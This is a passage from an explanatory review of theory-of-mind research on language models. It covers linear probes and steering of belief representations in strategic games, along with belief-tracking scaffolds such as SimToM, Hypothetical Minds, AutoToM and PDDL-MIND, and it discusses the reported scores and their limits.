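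The expected answers are open to some doubt, especially when neither player knows the other's profession. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches". If both players reasoned this way, they would win the game, but the researchers would not count this as the expected result. No human comparison shows which word people would choose.

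Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage, since the researchers used it to write the scenarios. It would probably choose the same words for a profession when playing as it did when writing. Each model played only ten games per combination of condition and prompt, so a score of 30% means three games. Because each model played with a copy of itself, the two players shared associations, much like two Decrypto programs with the same embedding. Rocca and colleagues plan to pair different models with each other and with people, which would show how much of the coordination depends on shared associations.

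## Where belief information is lost inside the model

An agent's bad move doesn't show what went wrong. A model playing poker may fail to work out that its opponent probably holds a high card, or it may work this out and then bet as if it hadn't. Asking the model doesn't settle which happened, because its answer may not match the information it had when it acted. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers inside a model as it chooses a move.

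### Reading a belief with a linear probe

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and the next layer computes a new list from these. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact from a hidden state. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the opponent's card is above 10, it gives the probability

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

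Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and *σ* turns any number into a probability. To train the probe, researchers run the model through many games in which they know the card, and adjust *w* and *b*, but not the model, until the predictions are as accurate as possible. They then test the probe on new games. To predict the exact card, the probe computes one score per card and converts the scores into probabilities.

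*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) explains why a hidden state might contain such an estimate. A model trained on records of poker games predicts the next move best if it accounts for the hands each player could hold.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on false-belief stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, either while Noor watches or without her seeing. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains, then trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it. The probes read the attention heads of Mistral-7B, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Probes on many heads could predict the statement's truth. On most heads, the probes for Noor's belief did no better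 than guessing, but on some heads in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar heads in models that take in images or video as well as text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe other researchers' finding that such belief representations become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning. In that research, the representations of other people's beliefs also shifted with changes in wording that shouldn't matter.

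A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. If the hidden state contained a record of every bet, the probe might learn to estimate the card from the bets, even if the model never did. And if the model did make the estimate, its later layers might not use it.

Researchers test whether a model uses belief information by changing its hidden state and checking whether its output changes. Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral's hidden state in the direction their probe associated with a character holding a false belief. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while a shift in a random direction had no effect. But accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%, so part of the gain came from making the model more likely to answer that a character was mistaken. On questions about what a character would do in false-belief stories, accuracy rose only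 from 30% to 41%.

### Three games with hidden information

Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu applied probes to models that choose actions in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, two players each choose A or B, and a table gives the points for every combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from past rounds.
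- In an enlarged version of Kuhn Poker, three players each get one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among the remaining players wins.
- In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to hide not knowing it. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

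The models had to reply with only an action and no written reasoning. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's prediction the model's "internal belief", meaning the most accurate estimate that a linear formula can extract from that state, whether or not the model uses it.

### From observations to beliefs

The researchers compared the probes with the models' answers to direct questions about five hidden facts: the opponent's probability of playing A, the Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card, the chameleon's identity and the secret word. The probes were more accurate on all but the secret word.

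The secret word was an exception because the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for it. Cards run from 1 to 20 in every game, but the candidate words have no natural order and change with the category. The researchers instead measured how closely the hidden state matched the model's own representation of each candidate word. This method is cruder, so the result doesn't show that the model had less information about the word than it could state.

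Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the probes, rather than the model, were doing the inference. They fitted a linear formula to the game's payoffs and past actions instead of to the model's hidden states. The formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which requires little more than counting. It did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or telling two types of opponent apart, so the model must have done part of the inference in those two cases.

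The comparison with the models' own answers is less fair. In the matrix games, the probes were trained on 2,600 games with known answers, while the models answered without such training. Some of the probes' lead may come from this training, which lets a probe correct for a model's regular errors. Models also answer more accurately when they can reason first, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in a later part of the study.

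### Combining several inferences

In another set of matrix games, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to work out which one it faced. The researchers made this harder by adding steps, which they call reasoning hops:

| Hops | What the prompt reveals about each type | Probe accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How often it plays A | Above 75% for the larger models |
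| 2 | How often it plays A in blue rounds and in red rounds | Below 65% |
| 3 | Its payoff table, from which the model must derive how it plays | No better, and sometimes close to chance |

A more flexible, nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the probes' simplicity isn't the main cause. The two-hop games did contain the evidence, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on them than on one-hop games when they could reason in writing. The models in Ackerman's study also had trouble without written reasoning when a scenario contained more changes of belief.

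In a version that always stated the payoffs, Llama chose the best reply to the opponent's true type in 94% of three-hop games, more often than in one-hop games, so good play didn't follow the same pattern. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may have acted directly on the history and payoffs without identifying the opponent. A simpler explanation may be that the 94% partly reflects how the researchers scored ties. In their example prompt, a first-type opponent playing its equilibrium strategy chooses A about half the time, and either reply then earns the model about 6.4 points on average, so neither reply is wrong.

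The researchers also tested how easily a probe could recover each of the opponent's past actions from Llama's hidden state in round 15. The first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover, and those in the middle took the most training. The researchers warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and cheating in between. But they didn't test such an opponent, and an action that is harder for a probe to recover may still influence the model's choice.

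### Updating a belief by Bayes' rule

A player should revise its belief about an opponent after every action. Suppose *b*<sub>*t*</sub>(2) and *b*<sub>*t*</sub>(1) are the probabilities it gives to types 2 and 1 after round *t*, and *π*<sub>2</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>) and *π*<sub>1</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>) are the probabilities that each type would play the action it has just seen. Bayes' rule requires

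log [*b*<sub>*t*</sub>(2) / *b*<sub>*t*</sub>(1)] − log [*b*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(2) / *b*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(1)] = log [*π*<sub>2</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>) / *π*<sub>1</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>)]

The left side is the change in belief, and the right side is the strength of the evidence. In one of the prompts, type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63. A player starts by thinking the types are equally likely, then sees the opponent play A. The evidence favours type 2 by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25 to 1, so the right side is log 2.25 = 0.81. The player should now give type 2 a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%. If the opponent then plays B, the odds shrink by a factor of 0.37 / 0.72 = 0.51, and the probability falls to 54%.

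A model that moved only from 50% to 60% after the first A would have changed its log odds by log 1.5 = 0.41, half the correct amount.

Sobotka and colleagues collected such changes from hundreds of games and calculated their correlation with the changes Bayes' rule requires, which they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. A model whose changes were always half the required size would still score a perfect 1, so they also report the slope of the line relating the model's changes to the required ones, which would be 0.5 in that case.

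The probes' coherence started well above that of the models' stated beliefs but fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in the other two games. In the matrix games, Llama's slope started near 1 and then dropped, which means Llama increasingly underreacted to new actions. Stated beliefs also became less coherent, though more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

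One possible reason is that the model tracks how often the opponent has played A. Under Bayes' rule, an action shifts the odds by the same factor in round 15 as in round 1. But in round 15, an action changes the observed frequency by at most 7 percentage points, so a model that relied on the frequency could easily react too little.

### From beliefs to actions

To measure how much the models lose by not acting on their beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each would have earned in the matrix games by choosing the best reply to the belief decoded by the probe. Llama's own play closed 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. The best reply to its decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. Across the three models, acting on the decoded belief would have earned more in about 95% of games.

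The 95% figure is less bad than it sounds because it includes very small gains. The researchers compared payoffs using the probabilities a model gave to A and B, so a model that gave the better action 90% would still lose a little. But they reached the same conclusion when they used only each model's most likely action, and Llama's 34% shows that its losses were large.

Some matrix games don't require beliefs about the opponent. In the example prompt, choosing B earns the model more than choosing A whether the opponent plays A (9.6 points against 4.2) or B (7.9 against 4.4), so the model should choose B whatever it believes. If all the payoffs are independent random numbers, half of all two-by-two games have an action like this. A mistake in such a game shows that the model has trouble using the payoff table. LLAMA-3 had this trouble when it played badly even though its prompt stated the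 partner's next move.

### Steering the hidden state

Steering tests more directly whether a belief affects the choice. The researchers add a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state (*h* + *αw*) to push the model towards a different belief. For example, they can push it towards the belief that its opponent mostly plays B, then check whether its choices move closer to those it makes against an opponent who actually mostly plays B.

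In the matrix games, steering moved choices in the right direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. It did no better than chance for gpt-oss in poker and for the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use the cruder word-matching method.

These results show that the decoded beliefs have some influence on the models' choices in the matrix games. The effect may be weak because the models make little use of their estimates, or because they use a richer representation that the probe captures only in part. Sobotka and colleagues accept that steering can't distinguish between these explanations, but argue that in both cases the models are failing to use accurate information. Probes could read the opponent's type in the layers where the model forms its action, so the information is still available late in the process.

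Other experiments suggest caution about steering. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to fetch a key and open a door. There were no other agents, so the beliefs concerned only the model's own situation. Steering the model towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random steering. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that called its second choice correct was far more effective: the model switched to that choice every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was 95% or more.

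Researchers can get much stronger effects by looking for the part of the hidden state that controls an answer instead of the part that best predicts a fact. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is red. Copying a small part of the hidden state from one example to another reliably changed the colour the model gave for Anna's belief. The same part controlled answers about the real colour, and a different part determined whether the model answered about Anna's belief or about reality. These tests covered only stated beliefs, not actions, but they show that a weak result from steering with a probe's weights doesn't rule out a strong causal role for beliefs.

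Some of a model's skill at false-belief tasks may come from a more general ability. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The representation could be an outdated photograph as well as a false belief. The researchers leave open whether other parts of the model deal specifically with beliefs.

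### A preference for the letter A

Part of the gap between belief and action came from a bias towards particular action labels, unrelated to the opponent. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best reply to the decoded belief, but when B was the best reply, its probability was much lower and varied widely. The extra probability stayed with the letter A even when Sobotka and colleagues listed B first, so the bias was towards the letter rather than the first position. GPT-5.4 mini favoured B instead, and the reasoning models mostly lacked the bias.

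The researchers also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices a great deal and reduced the letter bias, but it didn't reliably raise payoffs. Text evidently affects the choice more than the same information in the hidden state does, but the model still has to calculate which action has the higher payoff.

### When the model reasons before it acts

The main probing results in these three games come from open models with 20 to 70 billion weights that chose without visible reasoning. Two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, showed broadly similar patterns in the matrix games. Researchers can't probe closed models, so Sobotka and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 mini's play with the best reply to its stated beliefs. The best reply would have earned more in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games.

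Reasoning seems to make the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues measured how much value the model lost by not taking the best action given its decoded belief. The loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The decoded beliefs became less precise, so the improvement didn't come from knowing the grid better.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They stopped its reasoning after each sentence and recorded the probabilities it gave to five types of opponent and to its own two actions. The model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its planned action did, and usually settled first.

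| Opponent | Identified, before → after reasoning | Probability of best action, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Plays at random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Cooperates until the first defection | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence of belief-based play than it seems. Reasoning made the model more likely to defect against every opponent. Defecting is the best action against the first three, and against the fourth once it has stopped cooperating. Only tit-for-tat consistently rewards cooperation, and reasoning made the model play worse against it. The model could therefore have improved against the other four without knowing whom it faced, as it did against the random player. But its beliefs did matter against tit-for-tat, where it tended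 to cooperate in the rounds in which it identified the opponent correctly.

In 94.6% of the rounds where the model misidentified a tit-for-tat opponent, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Some of these errors are understandable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a strategy of always defecting.

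## Prompts and programs that track beliefs for the model

Reasoning models often write out who saw what before they act. A scaffold can prompt other models to do the same, or it can do part of that reasoning for them. The Foresee and Reflect prompt and the notes in the bomb game were early examples. Later scaffolds differ in how much of the reasoning they take over. The difference is easiest to see in the dinner scene, where the robot moves the cup from the table to the kitchen shelf while the person is out of the room.

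### Removing what a character did not see

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) splits a belief question into two prompts, a method called SimToM. The first prompt gives the model the story and asks which events a named character knows about. For the person at dinner, the model should leave out the fact that the robot moved the cup. The second prompt contains only the events the character knows about and asks where the person will look. This prompt doesn't mention the shelf, so the model will answer that the person will look on the table.

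They tested SimToM on ToMi, the Sally–Anne stories that Thinking for Doing also uses, and on BigToM, a set of more natural stories written with GPT-4. These are the scores on false-belief questions:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, ToMi | GPT-4, ToMi | GPT-3.5, BigToM | GPT-4, BigToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 67.3% | 25.5% | 41.0% | 89.0% |
| Reason step by step | 34.0% | 74.3% | 56.3% | 93.3% |
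| SimToM | 81.0% | 87.8% | 70.5% | 92.0% |

GPT-4 had little room to improve on BigToM, and it may have had an advantage on stories it had helped to write.

In further tests with GPT-3.5, combining both steps in one prompt lowered the ToMi score from 81% to 59%. Keeping two prompts but using the first for general reasoning, instead of for finding what the character knows, lowered the score to 32%. When people did the filtering in the first step, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on both sets, so most of its remaining mistakes came from that step.

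The second step hardly needs theory of mind, because once the move is gone from the story, a model can answer correctly by reporting where the cup is. In the first step, the model itself works out what the person saw, but the scaffold specifies whose knowledge to consider, using a program that picks the character's name out of the text.

SimToM also assumes a narrator who reports everything. Wilf and colleagues tested it on 30 questions about real-life situations, such as why someone had not answered a message. To answer these, the model had to add information about a person's thoughts instead of removing it, and it sometimes made up details.

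### Proposing hypotheses and scoring them

A robot that has watched the person on many evenings can guess how they search and check the guess against what they do next. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that works this way. In the dinner scene, it would go through these steps:

1. The language model reads a record of past events and proposes a hypothesis in words, such as "The person looks where they last saw the object." An earlier hypothesis might be "The person always starts in the kitchen."
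2. The model predicts the person's next move separately from each of the leading hypotheses, up to five by default, and from the new one.
3. A program compares each prediction with what the person does. The reward *r* is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and the hypothesis's value *V* changes by the rule *V* ← *V* + 0.3(*r* − *V*).
4. Once a hypothesis reaches a value of 0.7, the model plans its own actions around it. Until then it uses the newest hypothesis. It also sees the best hypotheses so far when it proposes another, so it can refine them.

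If a hypothesis starts at zero, four correct predictions in a row raise its value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, so it passes the threshold on the fourth. One wrong prediction then drops the value to 0.23. For the value to average 0.7 over a long period, the hypothesis has to predict correctly about 85% of the time.

Cross and colleagues tested Hypothetical Minds with GPT-4 in four games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. One is a version of Rock, Paper, Scissors in which players walk around a map and collect the resources they will play with. The closest comparison agent, PlanReAct, used the same model and planning code without the hypotheses. Hypothetical Minds earned more than PlanReAct in all nine scenarios of two-player Rock, Paper, Scissors and in every scenario of a cooking game, averaged over five episodes each. Without the scoring step, GPT-4 found the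 right hypothesis sometimes, but not consistently. Scoring and refinement seemed to help most against an opponent that always played the best reply to the agent's last move.

A winning hypothesis does not have to mention beliefs. For example, "This player always collects rock" describes a habit, and an agent that exploits that habit has functional theory of mind only in Riemer and colleagues' broad sense. People also supplied the rules of each game, decided which behaviour the model should predict, and wrote the program that steers the agent around the map.

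*ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to conversation. If the robot and the person could talk, the person might say, "I'll fill the cup before we eat." The robot would list three guesses about the person's beliefs, desires and intentions, each with a level of confidence. It would then predict the person's next reply from its best guess and compare the prediction with the real reply. In a step called counterfactual reflection, it would also predict what the person would have said if the guess were wrong, and change the guess if the alternative fit better.

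In the test, one agent had hidden beliefs and wishes, and the other had to comfort or persuade it. A conversation succeeded if the first agent judged within ten turns that the other had understood it. With GPT-4, the full method raised the success rate from 43% to 55% in comforting and from 45% to 55% in persuasion. With GPT-3.5, the rate rose by 12 points in comforting and 6 in persuasion. With about 100 conversations per condition, any one of these gains could be due to chance, although the rate rose in all four comparisons.

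The judge was a language model, so Yang and colleagues also had people compare the guesses with the hidden beliefs. On a combined measure of precision and recall, GPT-4's guesses about beliefs improved from 0.36 to 0.46 in the comforting task, but its guesses about intentions stayed at about 0.3. The paper's column labels for recall and the combined measure appear to be swapped. GPT-4 also became better at judging whether the other agent had understood it in the comforting task, but hardly changed in the persuasion task.

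### Inferring a belief from an action

Bayesian methods replace a verbal score with a probability. Suppose *o* is what the person has observed, *b* is a belief they might hold, and *a* is what the robot sees them do. Then

*P*(*b* | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *b*) *P*(*b* | *o*)

The last term is how likely the belief was before the action, and *P*(*a* | *b*) is how likely someone with that belief is to take that action. Researchers call this inverse planning because it works back from an action to the thoughts behind it.

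Say the robot isn't sure whether the person glimpsed it carrying the cup. It gives a 70% chance that they think the cup is on the table and 30% that they think it is on the shelf. The person then walks towards the kitchen. Someone who believed the cup was on the shelf would do this 90% of the time, and someone who believed it was on the table 10% of the time. The probability that the person believes it is on the shelf is now

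(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 79%

The robot can probably leave the cup where it is. But if the person might also want a jug from the kitchen, they might go to the kitchen half the time even if they believed the cup was on the table, and the estimate falls to 44%. A method that infers beliefs from actions therefore has to consider goals too.

Designers once had to list the possible beliefs and goals by hand for each task. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to do this instead. The model reads the story and question and proposes which mental states and moments matter. The system then generates possible beliefs, computes their probabilities, and uses the result to adjust the proposal and try again.

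*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova et al., 2026) compared models with and without AutoToM. On BigToM's belief questions, AutoToM raised Llama-3-70B's score from 81% to 98% but left the newer Qwen3-32B's at 90%. On OpenToM, another set of stories, it lowered both models' belief scores by 6 or 7 points.

Their own method tracks several beliefs at once. The person might believe both that the cup is on the table and that the robot has been tidying, and the second belief makes the first less likely. If *b*<sub>*t*</sub> is the whole set of beliefs at step *t*, the method calculates

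*P*(*a*<sub>1:*T*</sub>, *b*<sub>1:*T*</sub> | *o*<sub>1:*T*</sub>) = Π<sub>*t*</sub> *P*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *b*<sub>*t*</sub>) *P*(*b*<sub>*t*</sub> | *b*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Each set of beliefs depends on the previous set and the new observation, and each action depends on the current beliefs. A language model with fixed weights converts the text into numbers. A separate program learns from recorded actions how the beliefs affect one another and the choice of action, and this training makes the system partly specialized.

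The main test used surveys of people who had lived through wildfires. Given what each person had observed, the system predicted what they did next and whether they evacuated. With Qwen3-32B, it correctly predicted 92% of the intermediate actions and 95% of the final decisions. Qwen3-32B alone scored 31% and 69%, and AutoToM scored 38% and 77%.

The plain model is a weak comparison for the final decisions. Five of the six models scored exactly 68.88% on these, and their second reported score, which weights both decisions equally, is what a program would get by giving everyone the same answer. The trained system had seen how residents behaved, so part of its lead may come from knowing that people's decisions varied. The residents' own survey ratings are better evidence that it tracked beliefs. It had not trained on those ratings, yet its estimates agreed with most of them more closely than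 the other methods' estimates did.

### Reasoning about someone who reasons back

Suppose the robot and the person play a game in which the robot hides the cup and the person gets one chance to find it. A person who doesn't think about the robot looks on the table. A robot that expects this hides the cup on the shelf. A person who predicts this move looks on the shelf, and a robot that predicts the person's reasoning leaves the cup on the table.

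Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, put a program around Llama-2-70B that repeats this reasoning. The model first reads the rules and picks an action. The program then tells it what the opponent is likely to do and asks for a reply, many times over. In two of the three versions, it also calculates how many points each reply would earn and keeps the best. The final output is a mixed strategy, which gives a probability for each action. The versions differ in which opponent the model prepares for:

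- The first prepares only for the previous round's strategy, so in the cup game it would switch between table and shelf forever.
- The second prepares for a mixture of all earlier rounds, which in the cup game would approach half table and half shelf.
- The third prepares for the Nash equilibrium among the actions found so far.

In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide troops among battlefields, Llama-2 on its own favoured weak plans, such as leaving two fields empty. Asking it to reason about the opponent first helped only a little. The second and third versions beat both of these approaches. The first version kept cycling through strategies, and a well-prepared opponent could beat it every time. Results in other games varied. In an auction where every bidder pays, the third version only tied with the plain model and did not beat the model that reasoned about its opponent first.

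Much of the performance here comes from the program, which checks the replies or solves the game itself. Kempinski and colleagues prove that an idealised form of the third version always reaches the equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting every action, a condition that a random number generator would also meet.

### Separating errors of reading, tracking and belief

A model that gives the wrong answer about the cup may have misread the story, lost track of the cup, or failed to work out what the person thinks. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, built PDDL-MIND to tell these apart. PDDL is a formal language for planning problems, in which each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. The researchers wrote a small set of rules by hand for actions such as moving, opening, grabbing, dropping and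 telling. The method then has four steps:

1. The language model turns the opening of the story into a list of facts, such as the cup being in the dining room.
2. It turns the events into actions, such as `grab robot cup dining_room` and `drop robot cup kitchen`.
3. A program carries out each action if its conditions hold and skips it otherwise. The robot can grab the cup only if both are in the same room. The program also records what each person has seen or heard.
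4. The model receives this checked record and answers the question.

The researchers tested GPT-4o on three benchmarks. MMToM-QA asks about the beliefs and goals of one person at home, MuMa-ToM adds more people and some conversation, and FanToM consists of conversations that people join and leave.

| What GPT-4o receives | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story, with step-by-step reasoning | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
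| Actions, with rules the model wrote itself | 74.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| Actions, with hand-written rules but no checking | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| Actions and checked states | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| (People) | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

(Another table in the paper gives 78.5% for the full method on FanToM.)

Turning the story into a list of actions with the hand-written rules removed 41% of GPT-4o's errors on MMToM-QA, 65% on MuMa-ToM and 54% on FanToM. Checked states removed a further 28%, 16% and 10% of the original errors. That is less than half of the errors left after parsing on every benchmark, although Yi and colleagues write that state tracking accounts for most of them.

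They also examined 40 of the full method's failures on the first two benchmarks. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete. In one, the model had listed a kitchen cabinet as a room, so the program rejected the attempt to open it. In the other 27, the reasoning was wrong even though the record was right. For example, after Karen opened a microwave, saw a bag of chips and closed the door again, GPT-4o concluded that she had been looking for chips.

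Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test reading and state tracking, and they advise designers to keep the questions that models still get wrong when given a checked record. This is a sensible way to find harder questions about belief. But the record includes what each person has seen, which is most of what a model has to work out to answer a Sally–Anne question. If working that out is part of theory of mind, the program also did some of the belief reasoning.

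The gains on MMToM-QA also came mainly from questions about goals. GPT-4o's score rose from 44% to 86% on goal questions and from 85% to 91% on belief questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% on belief questions with or without the program. The overall score doesn't show that the belief questions were already easy for that model.

A benchmark for agents has a different purpose. A robot that loses track of the cup disappoints the person as much as one that misjudges what the person believes, so the benchmark should test for both errors, even if its designers also measure them separately.

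### Worked examples compared with common sense

A designer can also show a model how to reason by giving it solved examples. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested this in a grid of walls, keys and locked doors, where an agent helps a simulated person reach a gem. The person walks a few steps and then gives an instruction that may be incomplete or ambiguous. In one scenario, the person asks for the red key while walking towards a blue one. There are two red keys, and one is behind a blue door. The agent should infer that the person is fetching the blue key themselves, and bring the red key that is within reach.

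One prompt, the commonsense prompt, gave the rules and two walkthroughs with pictures of the grid in text form. The other gave seven worked examples with written reasoning. The researchers scored whether each agent recognised the person's goal and whether it put the steps of the joint plan in the right order:

| | Goal, commonsense prompt | Goal, worked examples | Plan, commonsense prompt | Plan, worked examples |
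|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |

Fifty-two students did the same task with information similar to that in the commonsense prompt. They recognised the goal 80% of the time and got the plan right 71% of the time, so worked examples brought GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to about the human level. The test had only 20 scenarios, which means DeepSeek-R1's 20-point gain on goals amounts to four scenarios. Of the three models, only GPT-4o made statistically significant gains.

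The comparison shows that task-specific teaching helped, particularly for GPT-4o, but not how much of the improvement came from the examples. The commonsense prompt also has two solved cases, and the other prompt adds rules, including one that tells the model to apply theory of mind to find the desired gem. Saad and colleagues also chose the number of examples and the extra rules by trying out different prompts. The scenarios test whether an agent can infer a goal, and they provide little evidence about reasoning over false beliefs.

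### Whose ability is it?

SimToM's first prompt is the best evidence that prompting can draw on an ability the model already had. The question of which events someone knows about fits almost any story, and the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model does the filtering itself. A control that replaced filtering with general reasoning also rules out the possibility that any extra prompt would have helped.

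The designer deserves more of the credit when the scaffold contains knowledge about the task or does a calculation that the model gets wrong. Examples include the human-written perspectives, the payoff calculations in Game of Thoughts and PDDL-MIND's rules. When GPT-4o had to write those rules itself, it scored 10 to 13 points lower than with the full method. It still scored far higher than with the story alone, so it could supply much of the structure once the designers had told it what form to use.

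Even a general prompt determines when the model reasons about beliefs. A designer could prompt the household robot on every turn to consider what the person has seen, but this would require an extra call to the model each time.

Reasoning models already do some of this without a scaffold, so they may gain less from one. Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of stories, with questions about what a character believes and what the character will do:

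| DeepSeek-R1 with | SimpleToM, belief / action | BigToM, belief / action | OpenToM, belief / action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 86% / 73% | 89% / 79% | 76% / 86% |
| SimToM | 61% / 58% | 74% / 83% | 85% / 76% |
| AutoToM | 94% / 78% | 98% / 86% | 73% / 68% |

SimToM lowered four of the six scores, and AutoToM raised four. Some of SimToM's losses may come from mistakes in the first prompt. If the model wrongly removes an event there, it has no chance to notice in the second prompt, whereas a model that reasons over the whole story can go back and check.

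Some of the losses may have simpler causes. SimToM also cut Qwen3-32B's score on BigToM beliefs from 90% to 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the answer format. All the SimToM scores on SimpleToM are whole percentages and most of the other scores are not, so the scores may be based on different numbers of questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, is the newest model in any of these studies. On MuMa-ToM, it scored 59% with step-by-step reasoning and 89% with PDDL-MIND. Yi and colleagues also had the model describe the changing states itself, without a program to check them. Claude then scored 86%, so it could evidently track most of those stories when prompted to. On MMToM-QA, however, it scored only 67% when it described the states itself, slightly below its score with ordinary reasoning, compared with 91% with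 PDDL-MIND.

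## General-purpose models compared with agents trained for the task

In the bomb game, a GPT-4 team with no practice finished almost as quickly as a team that had trained for millions of steps. Comparisons in other games have had different results, partly because the language models and trained agents rarely had the same help. Some earlier researchers used a language model as the starting point for training an agent, rather than comparing the two.

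### A head start from text

Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, turned GPT-2, an early and small OpenAI model, into a controller for tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home. The controller works like this:

1. A program writes the goal, the actions so far and the visible objects as text, for example "put two apples inside the fridge".
2. GPT-2's network converts each word into a list of numbers, and the program averages the lists.
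3. A new output layer uses the average to give every possible action a probability, and the agent takes the most probable valid one.

GPT-2 never writes anything here. The researchers trained the whole network, including GPT-2's own weights, to copy 20,000 demonstrations by a planning program. For each demonstration, training reduces

−Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ln *π*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *g*, *h*<sub>*t*</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>)

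where *π* is the probability that the network gives to the planner's action *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, given the goal *g*, the history *h*<sub>*t*</sub> and the observation *o*<sub>*t*</sub>. The result is a specialist agent whose weights started out as those of a language model.

To find out what the pre-training added, the researchers also trained the same network from random weights. They tested both versions on familiar kinds of task and on new combinations. For instance, the agent had practised with plates and with fridges, but had never put a plate in a fridge.

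| Version of the agent | Familiar tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on text, then trained on the task | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| Trained on the task only | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| Pre-trained, with GPT-2's weights frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |

Pre-training gave no advantage on familiar tasks and added 11 points on new combinations. The paper's headline gain of 43.6% comes from a comparison with simpler networks that differed in architecture as well as pre-training, so 11 points is the better estimate of the effect of pre-training on text.

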